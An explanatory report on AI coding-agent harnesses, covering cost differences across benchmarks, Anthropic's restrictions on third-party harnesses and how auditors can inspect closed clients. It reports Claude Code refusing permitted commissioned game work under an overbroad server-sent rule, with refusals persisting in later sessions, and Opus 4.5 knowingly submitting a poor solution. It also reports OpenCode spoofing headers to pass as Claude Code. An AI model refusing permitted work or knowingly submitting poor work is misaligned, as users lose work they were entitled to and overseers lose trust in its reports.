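Harnesses that solve the same number of tasks can differ widely in cost. For GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found that each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. For Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

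Part of the cost comes from the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness sends at every step. These took up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent still used the most tokens overall, and it took 141 steps compared with Claude Code's 104.

No harness was cheapest in every study. Claude Code cost less than CORE-Agent with all four Claude models on CORE-Bench. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which asks models to build AI agents, Claude Code used about 1.5 times as many tokens as the benchmark's own harness with Opus 5 and three times as many with Opus 4.8. The comparison was uneven because the benchmark's harness had spending limits that did not apply to Claude Code.

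Arjmandi estimated that deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's SDK, and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's. An earlier version of the paper gave much higher ratios because the software counted some of deepagents' tokens twice. The corrected figure for Anthropic is still uncertain because 58 runs have no record of token use, and including their costs could make Anthropic's SDK the more expensive of the two.

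### Why the findings differ

Some reported differences come from how researchers connect a harness to a test. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Scoring errors can also make a harness look weaker than it is. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

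Limits on time and tokens can also affect harnesses unequally. Arjmandi's 20-minute limit interrupted deepagents much more often than the vendor SDKs. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, limited Goose and OpenHands to 40 turns but could not set the same limit for OpenCode. METR raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million to test whether the smaller budget had limited its performance, and the result barely changed.

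Companies may also tune models and harnesses to each other, for example by training a model on records of work done in their own harness and then adjusting the harness to the model's behavior. The HAL team suggested that this might explain why the Claude 4.5 models did so well in Claude Code. Such tuning would give model companies an advantage over independent harness makers.

There is good evidence that training can tie a model to particular tools. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on one harness's records lost up to 29 points in another harness, while models without that training changed much less. When Fan and colleagues gave the smallest Nemotron model only a shell, it kept requesting tools from its training that were no longer available, which ended 66% of its runs on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI says that it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, which the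 standard ARC-AGI-3 harness lacks.

But tuning does not ensure that a model does best in its company's harness. Opus 4.5 did as well in ReAct as in Claude Code on METR's tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scored slightly lower in Codex than in two other harnesses on RIFT. The strongest models may be able to adapt to any reasonable set of tools, or companies may train them in several harnesses.

The HAL team also suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped older models but hindered Opus 4.5, which would explain why Opus 4.1 scored higher than its successor in that harness. The planning results from Fan and colleagues are consistent with this, since support that a weak model needed did not improve the success rate of stronger ones. However, the HAL team had not tested the explanation and said it was unsure what had caused the difference.

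Most of these experiments also leave out the user. People often use Claude Code and Codex interactively, answering questions and correcting mistakes as the agent works. In METR's tests, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, such as saving the changes to version control, with no user there to accept. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor only at the last step of its plan, and submitted it anyway. A user could have replied to the offer or asked for another attempt. Clear progress reports, sensible requests for permission and an easy way to undo changes can make a harness much more useful without raising its score in an automated test.

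## How does control of the harness affect competition?

A company that owns both a leading model and a popular harness can decide which other harnesses may use the model and what they pay. So far, this power has affected competition more visibly than keeping source code secret has. In 2026, OpenCode and OpenClaw both had complete harnesses that could run Claude, but Anthropic's pricing rules determined whether people could use them with an ordinary Claude subscription.

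### Possible sources of advantage

Closed code gives its owner an advantage only if competitors cannot build something as good without it, and on coding tests they mostly can. Liu and Han found that Opus 5 solved about as many hard tasks after they removed Claude Code's editing tools or its command shell.

Four months after the Claude Code leak of March 2026, Constantin (2026), in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*, reported that companies were moving more of their spending to Claude Code. One IT consulting firm expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, after paying almost nothing in 2025. This suggests that secrecy was not the main reason for Claude Code's success, although the leak may still have slowed Anthropic's growth.

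A company can also train its model to work with its own harness. Constantin describes Claude Code as tuned for Anthropic's models. But in tests that ran the same model in several harnesses, the harness from the model's own company had no consistent advantage.

The owner of a harness can record usage data that the model's servers would not otherwise see, such as whether a programmer kept an edit. Anthropic can train models on data from its individual plans unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on data from Team and Enterprise plans. Much professional use therefore adds nothing to training. Outsiders can't tell how much the remaining data helps, because they can't compare versions of the product built with and without it.

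Default distribution is easier to observe. Claude Code comes with every paid Claude plan, so subscribers have already paid for it by the time they consider an alternative. Other companies can preinstall it in their own products, but Anthropic requires them to keep every sign-in method it offers. They also can't resell Claude or pay for it on their users' behalf. Each user has to pay Anthropic or a cloud provider directly, so these companies can't include the cost of the model in their own prices.

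The last source of advantage is control over price and access. A competitor can write its own code, collect its own data and find its own customers, but it needs Anthropic's permission to run Claude.

### Why companies open or close a harness

OpenAI and Google earn money when other people's software calls their models, which gives them a reason to make a harness easy to adopt. An open harness is also easier to build into other products, as GitHub and JetBrains have done with Codex.

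Outside contributions seem to matter less. Gemini CLI had hundreds of contributors when Google replaced it with a closed product, and OpenAI limits who can contribute code to its Agents SDK.

The usual argument for closing a harness is that competitors could otherwise copy details that were expensive to work out. A company may also want to limit how many versions of its product it supports, or to change the client and the server together. Google gave a version of the last reason when it moved users to Antigravity CLI.

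Preventing abuse is a stronger reason to keep a harness closed when a company charges different prices depending on the harness, because the company needs a way to recognize requests from the official one. If Anthropic published the code that marks Claude Code's requests as genuine, other harnesses could imitate the mark more easily. Anthropic could still keep that component closed and open-source the rest of the client. OpenAI has less need for such a mark as long as it lets other harnesses use its subscriptions.

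### How Anthropic restricted third-party harnesses

A Claude subscription has a fixed monthly price and a usage limit. The application programming interface (API), through which other software calls the model, charges per token. Before January 2026, people could run OpenCode on a subscription because it sent headers (labels attached to a request) that made its requests look like they came from Claude Code.

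Anthropic stopped this in January. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, announced that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness", VentureBeat reported. The safeguards also led to automatic bans for some users, which Anthropic said were a mistake and began to reverse. People could still use Claude in OpenCode if they paid for the API.

Shihipar wrote that Anthropic blocked unauthorized harnesses because they caused bugs and usage patterns it could not properly diagnose. Critics thought the real reason was money. Users on Hacker News compared the subscription to an all-you-can-eat buffet where Anthropic controlled how fast people could eat, and said third-party harnesses removed that control. One user estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices, while the largest individual plan cost $200. David Heinemeier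 Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". A developer known as banteg thought Anthropic had been gentle, since it could have closed the users' accounts or retroactively charged them API prices.

Like third-party harnesses, Anthropic's own Claude Code was running long automated jobs on fixed-price plans. VentureBeat traced the surge in Claude Code's popularity that winter to a plugin that kept the agent working in a loop until the tests passed.

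Anthropic's written rules caused further confusion. According to *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*, from Engineer's Codex, Anthropic changed its documentation to forbid using subscription login tokens "in any other product, tool, or service". After developers protested, Anthropic said that nothing was changing.

In April, Anthropic made the restriction explicit in an email to subscribers, which the Hacker News user firloop posted in *Tell HN*. The email said that plan limits would no longer cover third-party harnesses from April 4. Subscribers could still sign in to those harnesses with a Claude account, but they would have to pay for "extra usage", billed separately. Anthropic would enforce the rule on OpenClaw first, then on the others.

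Anthropic offered subscribers a refund, discounts of up to 30% on extra usage bought in advance, and a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription. On its support site, Anthropic said the credit was "to celebrate the launch of usage bundles" and listed it as $20 for Pro subscribers and $100 or $200 for Max subscribers.

This time Anthropic gave capacity as its reason. It wrote in the email that these tools "put an outsized strain on our systems" and that it had to prioritize customers using its core products. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for the way third-party tools use them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026).

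Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works for OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed product and then locking out the open-source one. The leaked source did include Kairos, an unreleased agent that would run continuously, much as OpenClaw does, but the resemblance doesn't show where Anthropic got the idea.

The leak probably did not cause the April rule, even though it happened only four days earlier. Steinberger said that he and the investor Dave Morin had tried to change Anthropic's mind and had got the rule delayed by a week. If so, Anthropic had planned to act in late March, before the leak.

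### Was capacity the real reason?

The replies to firloop's post contain the main arguments on both sides. One user, goosejuice, pointed out that every plan already had five-hour and weekly limits. If two people use the same number of tokens, it should not matter which harness they use, and Claude Code can also run repeated tasks automatically. On this view, Anthropic could have managed demand by lowering the limits for everyone, and chose its rule to keep people on its own products.

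Another user, jmalicki, replied that subscriptions work because most people do not reach their limits. People sleep and take weekends off, but an agent like OpenClaw can keep working. jmalicki guessed that it might use six to eight times as much as a person. Lower limits for everyone would penalize people who work intensively for a few hours and then stop. A third user, zozbot234, suggested charging continuous use more heavily against the limit, regardless of the harness.

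Some evidence supports Anthropic's explanation. Harnesses that do the same work can cost different amounts to serve because some make better use of prompt caching. Steinberger said that improvements from Cherny made the latest version of OpenClaw use the cache more efficiently. Anthropic would have had little reason to help with this if it only wanted to drive OpenClaw's users away.

But capacity does not explain why the rule depended on who made the harness. A limit on automated use would have covered Anthropic's own Agent SDK too. Anthropic announced such a limit in May, then suspended it before it took effect.

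### From the May credit to linked billing

On May 13, Anthropic announced that it would split each subscription into two parts from June 15. According to Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, one part would cover Anthropic's own tools, such as chat and Claude Code in the terminal. The other would cover the Agent SDK, third-party agents and `claude -p`, a command that runs Claude Code from a script, and subscribers would pay for it with a separate monthly credit.

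The change would have given a monthly credit to OpenClaw's users, who had been paying for all their use of Claude since April. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* described it as restoring support for outside tools. People who used the Agent SDK, or who ran Claude Code inside Zed, would no longer have been able to draw on their normal plan limits for that use. Anthropic would have charged use against the credit at full API rates, which would have made Claude more expensive for heavy users, according to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*. Some customers accused Anthropic of "gaslighting" them and said they were switching to Codex.

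Anthropic suspended the plan on June 15, the day it was due to start. It wrote in a note on its support page, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, that "for now, nothing has changed" and that the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps would still draw on subscription limits.

The note does not explain how this fits with the April rule, under which third-party harnesses did not draw on those limits. "Third-party app" probably meant software that runs Claude Code through the Agent SDK, as Zed does, and not a separate harness like OpenClaw. The Decoder described the May credit as covering third-party apps "built on the Agent SDK", but Anthropic's wording allows other readings.

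On October 7, Anthropic added a monthly API credit to some plans without changing the rules for subscriptions. Max subscribers receive $100 a month and Ultra subscribers $200. Team plans receive $20 or $100 per seat, depending on seat type, up to $500 in total, according to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. Subscribers claim the credit by linking their plan to a developer account. The credit covers API calls, including those made through the Agent SDK with an API key, but not interactive use of Claude Code. Unused credit expires at the end of the billing period.

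Someone with one of these plans can therefore create an API key, enter it in OpenCode and use up to $100 or $200 worth of Claude each month at no extra charge. This restores some of what they lost in April, though they still cannot use the plan's main allowance in OpenCode. Pro subscribers receive no API credit.

On November 17, Anthropic released a test version of "linked billing", which lets customers pay directly for the Claude calls that third-party apps make. Previously, the app's developer usually had to pay Anthropic and recover the cost from customers, or ask them to share an API key. IT之家's *Claude关联计费测试上线，第三方应用AI消费能“按需结算* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the developer can now choose who pays for each request. During the test, customers must set a monthly limit of at most $50 for each app.

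Linked billing could help small companies that cannot afford to pay for their customers' use in advance. But customers still pay for these calls through the API, and Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* states that they cannot use the new monthly credits for them. The requests run in the developer's account, so a customer's own data-deletion agreement with Anthropic does not automatically apply.

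### The rules in late 2026

Under Anthropic's rules, developers building products for other people should use an API key or a cloud provider. They may not offer a Claude subscription login in their own apps or send users' requests through Claude subscriptions. They can host an unmodified copy of Claude Code that users sign in to with their own subscriptions.

Anthropic leaves itself more discretion over individual users. Its *Log in to your Claude account* calls API keys the "preferred" way to use third-party tools, including open-source ones. Anthropic may allow some of these tools to work with a paid plan, but reserves the right to charge usage credits (formerly extra usage) instead of drawing on the plan's limits. It prohibits tools that misrepresent their identity to its servers, as OpenCode did before January.

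| How a person uses Claude | What pays for it |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, signed in with a paid plan | Plan limits, then usage credits if the user has turned them on |
| Agent SDK or `claude -p`, signed in with a paid plan | Plan limits |
| Third-party harness, signed in with a paid plan | Anthropic decides whether to allow it and may charge usage credits |
| Third-party harness or Agent SDK, with the user's own API key | Monthly API credit if the plan has one, then purchased credits |
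| Third-party app with linked billing | The customer's developer account, but not the monthly API credit |

The second and third rows show how the choice of harness can affect what a subscriber pays. A subscriber can run an automated job through the Agent SDK within the plan's limits, but Anthropic may charge for every token if the same job runs in OpenClaw. An independent developer who builds on a closed harness therefore gets better terms than one who builds an open alternative to it.

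Users also have little assurance that the rules will last. Anthropic announced or changed them at least five times between January and October, and the June note says only that nothing has changed "for now". A company planning a product around subscription access would have to allow for another change at short notice.

### The same work at two prices

To see how large the price difference can be, suppose a programmer gives an agent 100 tasks a month, five on each of 20 working days. Each task takes 40 calls to Claude Fable 5.2. An average call includes 50,000 tokens that the server has already processed and can read from its cache, 2,500 tokens of new input and 500 tokens of output.

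Anthropic's *Release notes* lists the model's fast mode at $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens. That is twice the standard price, so the standard prices are $8 and $40. Anthropic says input read from the cache costs $0.20 per million tokens.

| Part of the workload | Tokens per month | Price per million tokens | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input read from the cache | 200 million | $0.20 | $40 |
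| New input | 10 million | $8.00 | $80 |
| Output | 2 million | $40.00 | $80 |
| Total | 212 million | | $200 |

The work would cost $200 through the API, excluding tax and any extra charge for storing text in the cache. The Max plan costs $100 a month, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, so doing the work in Claude Code would cost half as much if it fits within the plan's limits. The two prices would be equal at 50 tasks a month. At 500 tasks, the API would cost $1,000, though a workload that large is less likely to fit within the plan.

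Anthropic's published limits don't show whether the 100 tasks would fit within the Max allowance. Anthropic describes that allowance as five times the Pro plan's, not as a number of tokens, and subscribers can use only half of their weekly limit on Fable. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that subscribers who reach a limit can buy usage credits and continue at standard API rates. A subscriber who did so would pay more than $100 for this workload.

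The October credit narrows the gap for people who already have a Max plan. Before October, a subscriber who did all of this work in OpenCode with an API key would have paid $100 for the plan and $200 for the API. The credit now covers $100 of the API charge, which lowers the total from $300 to $200. The subscriber would also still have the plan's whole Claude Code allowance. Doing all the work in Claude Code would still cost $100 less, so the subscriber would have to value OpenCode at an extra $100 a month to choose it.

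How the harness handles the cache can matter even more than the choice of payment. If a badly designed harness prevented the server from reusing any input, all 210 million input tokens would cost $8 per million, and the monthly bill would rise from $200 to $1,760. Independent harness makers therefore have a strong reason to get caching right, and Anthropic's concern about the cost of serving them is more plausible.

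The example shows a problem for a company that buys Claude through the API and sells a coding agent that competes with Claude Code. If customers compare its price with that of a Claude subscription, the company may have little room to charge for its own work. Economists call this a margin squeeze when a supplier's prices leave an equally efficient competitor unable to make a profit. The example compares only prices, so it does not show that Anthropic loses money on subscriptions or makes a large profit on the API. Establishing a margin squeeze would require knowing Anthropic's costs, the discounts it gives to large buyers, and how easily competitors could use other models instead.

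### How OpenAI and Google treat other harnesses

OpenAI used Anthropic's restrictions to attract customers. After the January block, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, announced that he was working with OpenAI to let people use their Codex subscriptions in OpenCode. His team also launched OpenCode Black, a $200 monthly plan that reportedly accessed models through a business API. In April, Steinberger said OpenAI and several Chinese companies still supported OpenClaw. When Anthropic announced its May credit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

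These offers limit what Anthropic can gain by restricting access, because dissatisfied customers can switch to a competitor. But the offers may not last. The Decoder thought Anthropic probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic, since it had the strongest models at the time and Steinberger had originally built the software around Claude. OpenAI might reconsider its prices if the same demand moved to its own servers. Axios likewise expected every company to move away from unlimited use eventually, because one agent can make thousands of requests, while a person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

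Google has also acted against the use of subscriptions in other harnesses, at least in some cases. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Account Suspended (403 ToS) due to OpenClaw usage*, a user reported losing access after connecting OpenClaw to a Google AI subscription. The user said they had not known this broke Google's terms and promised to use an API key in future. This is one person's account and does not show how widely Google enforces the rule. Google later went further than Anthropic in one respect by stopping individual subscribers from using its own open harness, Gemini CLI.

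### Contract terms against competitors

Section D.4 of Anthropic's commercial terms, which VentureBeat quotes, also forbids customers from using Claude to develop "a competing product or service". This includes training rival AI models. Customers may not copy or reverse engineer Anthropic's services either.

The wording is broad enough to cover companies that don't train models. A startup that used Claude to write code for a rival coding agent might be building a "competing product". But Anthropic sells API access to Cursor and other companies whose agents compete with Claude Code, so it does not treat every competing harness as a breach. The uncertainty could still discourage a small company that depends on Claude, since Anthropic decides when to enforce the clause.

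VentureBeat described two cases in which Anthropic cut off a competing AI company. In August 2025, Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to the Claude API. OpenAI had reportedly been using Claude to compare models and test safety responses, and Anthropic objected that OpenAI's staff were also using Claude Code. In January 2026, staff at Elon Musk's xAI lost access to Claude in Cursor. xAI co-founder Tony Wu told them Cursor had said that Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors.

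The xAI case shows that a model company can control access to its model even inside another company's harness. Cursor had its own customers, but Anthropic could still decide which of them used Claude.

A harness maker can also lose access to a model without any reported breach. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a coding editor, less than a week's notice that it would cut off nearly all the Claude capacity Windsurf bought directly. Windsurf stopped offering Claude to free users, asked other users to supply their own API keys, and promoted Google's Gemini as an alternative. It restored direct access for paying customers some weeks later. Windsurf already had a harness and needed the model, so being able to read Claude Code's source code would not have helped it.

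### Customers who switch

Harness makers face pressure from their own customers as well. Cursor moved most customers to usage-based billing in 2025, and some received much higher renewal quotes in 2026. Constantin reports that an IT consulting firm had paid about $200,000 a year for 800 licences. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same use, which the firm negotiated down to $250,000. The drugmaker Sanofi and the security company Druva faced roughly fivefold increases.

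The size of the consulting firm's discount suggests that it had a credible alternative. Sanofi's chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, said he might not renew with Cursor because "I get a better deal with Claude Code". Switching would save money now, but it would move Sanofi from a harness that offers several companies' models to one owned by Anthropic, which sells only its own models. If Anthropic later raised its prices, Sanofi might have to change both its harness and its model at once.

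Other companies avoided both products by adopting open-source harnesses, which Constantin says cut their bills by as much as 97%. The harness is unlikely to account for most of that saving. Even a threefold difference in cost, which Liu and Han found between two harnesses running GLM-5.3-Flash, would cut a bill by only two-thirds. A 97% cut is roughly a 33-fold reduction, so these companies had probably also moved to much cheaper models. An open harness makes that move easier because a company can change models while keeping its tools, instructions and working habits.

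Shared standards such as AGENTS.md and MCP make it easier to switch harnesses, but saved memories, detailed permission settings and prompts written for one model are harder to move.

Closed harnesses can run rival models too, as researchers did when they tested DeepSeek models and GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code. Users who do this depend on Anthropic for the harness and another company for the model. They also lose the main financial reason to choose Claude Code, since a Claude subscription does not cover another company's model.

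## What can an auditor learn with the source code and without it?

An auditor examining an agent's harness might ask which actions need approval, what data leaves the user's machine, what instructions the model receives, what the harness logs and what has changed since last week. Public source code gives the fullest answers about the client, because it shows how the client would behave in situations that nobody has tested. Without it, an auditor can read the company's documentation, test the product and examine logs of past runs.

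| Question | Public source code | Documentation | Watching the product | Action logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions need approval? | Every rule in the client, including rare cases | The intended rules | The outcome of each action tested | Approvals and refusals in past runs |
| What data leaves the machine? | Everything the client is able to send | What the company chooses to describe | What the client sent during the test | Only the transfers that the harness recorded |
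| What instructions does the model receive? | The client's prompt, and any code that fetches more text | Rarely the full text | The text of each captured request | The same text, if the log includes prompts |
| What is logged? | Every event the client can record | The main events and settings | Files and traffic during the test | Only the events that appear |
| What changed since last week? | Every changed line | The changes the company lists | Differences in the cases retested | Differences between similar runs |

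All four methods work poorly for software on the company's servers.

### Approvals

An auditor can learn Claude Code's intended permission rules from Anthropic's manual, but cases where the product breaks those rules are harder to find. According to Antunovic's *Claude Code Has a Remote Instruction Channel*, a researcher who read the permission code after the March 2026 leak found that Claude Code asked the user about some unusually complex commands that a deny rule should have blocked. Without the code, a tester would have found this flaw only by happening to try such a command.

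Logs are better for learning what happened in practice. Claude Code can export records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. Since October 15, 2026, these records have distinguished actions that the auto-mode classifier judged from those that a permission rule settled, according to Anthropic's changelog. A company can count the actions the classifier blocked and, with an extra setting, see which built-in rule each one matched. The records don't show why the classifier matched an action to a rule.

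For some users, the final decision also depends on a server. On November 6, Anthropic changed auto mode for people who have turned off telemetry or feature flags. If Anthropic's server can't check an action, Claude Code now asks the user or refuses. It no longer falls back on the classifier in the client unless the user has chosen to keep it.

### Data that leaves the machine

An auditor without the source code can still learn what a program sends by recording its network traffic. In July 2026, a researcher called cereblab recorded the traffic of Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, which some reports still call xAI. The test used a 12-gigabyte repository of files that the model never read. The client exchanged about 192 kilobytes with the model but sent 5.1 gigabytes to the company's storage, according to The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories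 to xAI Storage* (2026). From one captured upload, cereblab recovered a file that the agent had explicit instructions not to open.

SpaceXAI turned off the uploads, promised to delete the data and, on July 15, published Grok Build's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence. Willison (2026) found remnants of the upload code in the published source, including a function that now always returns an error. The source therefore helped confirm the fix for a problem that the traffic had already revealed.

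SpaceXAI also said that the earlier versions respected users' choice to disable uploads. Readers can't check this in the repository, because SpaceXAI published the code as a single commit with no history. They would have to test an old copy of the program with uploads turned off.

Traffic reveals less when a client hides information in data it normally sends. In June 2026, the developer Thereallo inspected Claude Code's program file for privacy reasons and found a function that altered the date in the system prompt (Thereallo, 2026, *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*). The function ran only if the user had connected Claude Code to a server other than Anthropic's. It changed the hyphens in the date to slashes if the computer used a Chinese time zone. According to *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* (2026), it also replaced the apostrophe in "Today's" with one of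 three similar characters if the server's address matched a list of 147 domains or 11 keywords associated with AI labs.

Someone who recorded the traffic could have looked at this marker without noticing it, and a user with the standard settings would never have triggered it. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* dates the function to version 2.1.91, released on April 2. The leak came two days earlier, so people who studied the leaked version could not have seen the function in use. It stayed in the product for about three months.

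*Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed the marker after the discovery and that one of its engineers said the "experiment" was over. Anthropic may have wanted to detect companies that resell access to Claude or use its output to train their own models. In an open repository, anyone could have seen the function added as a dated change, so a company would have had less reason to try to hide it.

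### Instructions and logs

Outsiders can recover most of the instructions that Claude Code's client sends, even though Anthropic doesn't publish them. Zechner (2025) wrote a tool that records the client's requests and a website that compares the prompts and tool descriptions in any two versions. The software maker Piebald (2026) keeps a list of more than 500 prompts and prompt fragments and updates it within minutes of each release.

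Since October 14, Claude Code has saved the system prompt, tools and settings of every request in the transcripts it keeps on the user's machine. Anthropic says this lets people reproduce a request exactly from a shared transcript. It also gives auditors a simpler way to read what a closed client sent to the model in a given session. The transcript can't include anything that Anthropic's servers add later.

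A company can add the full text of requests to its OpenTelemetry records, but this copies whole conversations, which may contain source code and private data, into its logging system. *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* suggests recording tool names, commands, file paths and reasons for refusals instead.

The maker of a harness can also change what it logs. On October 21, Anthropic added an event to Claude Code for each action that a permission rule, the sandbox or another safeguard had stopped or questioned. On October 27, it stopped sending that event. An auditor who had based a weekly report on it would have seen the number of safety events drop to zero even if the agent's behaviour had not changed. Claude Code's changelog mentioned the removal in one line, while an auditor of an open harness could find the change that caused the drop in the source code.

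### Thirty-five versions of one harness

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, a July 2026 study, used public records of changes to measure how quickly five open harnesses changed between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenCode published 18 releases a week, Codex 12.4, Gemini CLI 10.3, Qwen Code 10 and OpenHands' command-line program 1.5. By comparison, the code editor VS Code published 0.8. Codex's developers made about 90 changes to the code each week, so an auditor would need a lot of time, or an AI model, to read them all.

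The study then tested one of the five, Qwen Code, which the Chinese company Alibaba adapted from Gemini CLI. The researchers ran each of 35 successive releases twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 3,500 runs. Half the tasks would take a human engineer between 15 minutes and an hour. Every release used the same open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B, which the researchers ran on their own server so that nobody could update it during the experiment. Each run had a 10-minute limit.

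The newer releases were no better at solving the tasks. Success rates ranged from 23% to 39%, with an average of 30.5% and no statistically significant trend, and one of the earliest releases had the highest score. But token use rose by roughly 70%, from an average of 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. The initial prompt had grown by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns. These increases compound because the harness resends the conversation on every turn.

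Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same share of tasks, 26%, but used 52% more tokens. The researchers could look for causes in the source code, where only six sets of changes separated the two versions. The likely causes were one that rewrote the search tools and another that altered how the harness presents tool results to the model. Both had passed all the project's automated tests, which checked that the code worked but not how many tokens the agent used.

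The explanations for changes in the success rate are weaker. Version 0.5.1 solved 34% of tasks, up from 27% for the previous version, and the study suggests that a five-line change to the model's default settings may have helped. But a release's two runs gave different results on about 12% of tasks. By a rough calculation, chance would typically move a release's score by 2 or 3 points. The 7-point rise was also picked from 34 comparisons between neighbouring releases, so it could be due to chance.

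The results also come from one harness and one fairly small model. Stronger models seem to depend less on the harness, so they might not show the same pattern.

Researchers could run part of this experiment on a closed harness. Liu and Han, for instance, tested a year-old version of Claude Code. They could measure whether success rates or costs had changed between versions, but they could not trace the difference to a particular piece of code. They would also have to make sure no remote setting had altered the old version's behaviour.

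### Anthropic's account of its own mistakes

Companies rarely explain in detail how changes to a harness have made a product worse. Anthropic did so in April 2026, after a month of complaints about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes:

- **March 4:** Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
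- **March 26:** Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- **April 16:** A new line in the system prompt told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, usually, no more than 100 in a final answer. Anthropic removed it on April 20, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop.

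Source code would have helped outsiders to different degrees with each of these changes. They didn't need it for the first, which Anthropic had announced inside the program. They could also have extracted the new line in the prompt without it, soon after the release, but they would not have learned the line's effect by reading it. Anthropic itself had tested the line for several weeks without noticing a problem.

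Public code would have been most useful for finding the bug, but Anthropic's staff had the code and the bug still got past several human and automated reviews. After users complained, Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments kept the bug from showing up in its own tests. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Outsiders with a similar model might have found it too, although the bug also involved Anthropic's API, whose code would probably have stayed closed.

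### The rule against recreating games

In late October 2026, Claude Code began to refuse some work on video games. By October 30, a YouTuber had posted on X the text of a new rule. It allowed original games and games based on the user's own designs, but included the instruction "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game." According to the post, quoted in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026), the rule had arrived from Anthropic's servers around October 27, and users had no setting to turn it off.

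Also on October 30, the owner of Conflict Simulations complained on GitHub that Claude Code was refusing commissioned work, and blamed "a server-side instruction". The company makes digital versions of board wargames for people who own the board games. According to *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had not announced the rule or mentioned it in its changelog.

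Anthropic soon confirmed that the rule existed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*, Anthropic's Addy Osmani wrote that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for Opus 5.5 because its usage policy prohibits using Claude to infringe intellectual property. A few days later, Osmani admitted that the rule had been too broad and announced a change in version 2.1.317. Users could now mention an existing game to describe how theirs should play, but if they asked for a direct copy, Claude would still refuse and suggest an original game with a similar feel, according to 凤凰网's *Claude Code 2.1.317放宽游戏开发限制* (2026), a Chinese news report.

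The rule probably did come from the server at first, although Osmani's statement did not say where Anthropic had stored it. The YouTuber's post named a feature flag, tengu_heron_brook, that a Hacker News user called matheusmoreira had found in version 2.1.150 in May. The client requested text from Anthropic's servers when it started, checked the flag again every 60 seconds and added any text it received to the system prompt. Earlier versions had a place for such text but never filled it. Anthropic's changelog had listed "no user-facing changes" for version 2.1.150.

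Anthropic acknowledged the channel the same day that a user reported it on GitHub, according to a tracker kept by the developer yurukusa. A member of the Claude Code team said they sometimes tested prompt changes this way, and named two settings that would turn it off. A rule sent through this channel could reach users without a new release, which would explain why the changelog did not mention it.

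Some of the evidence is less clear. Osmani tied the revised rule to a numbered version of the client, so the new wording may be in the client. Anthropic would not have needed a new release if all the text was still on its servers. The claim that users could not turn the rule off also conflicts with what Anthropic had said in May. If the rule came through the flag, the settings from May should have blocked it, unless Anthropic had changed how they worked. A user could have tested this by running one session with the settings and one without, then comparing the prompts in the transcripts.

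An auditor who relied only on refusals could have got both the date of the rule and the cause of the refusals wrong. The owner of Conflict Simulations later wrote that Claude Code had kept working on the games after October 27, and had refused only after being asked whether the rule affected them. The refusals then continued in new sessions on the same code. One commenter suggested that the model was now being shown its earlier refusal through the project's saved memory or history of changes.

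If the client's source code had been public, readers could have seen in May that the client added text from a server to the prompt, without examining a compiled program. They still could not have read the game rule until Anthropic sent it.

### What an open client leaves out

Remote settings can also make the same version behave differently for different people. Since October 26, Claude Code's VS Code extension has not fetched feature flags for users who have turned off the editor's telemetry. Organizations can store policies for Claude Code on Anthropic's servers, and since October 31 the client has applied them without asking the user. On November 6, Anthropic added a setting that stops the client from fetching feature flags, so each flag keeps its built-in value. An auditor therefore has to record the settings and flags as well as the version number.

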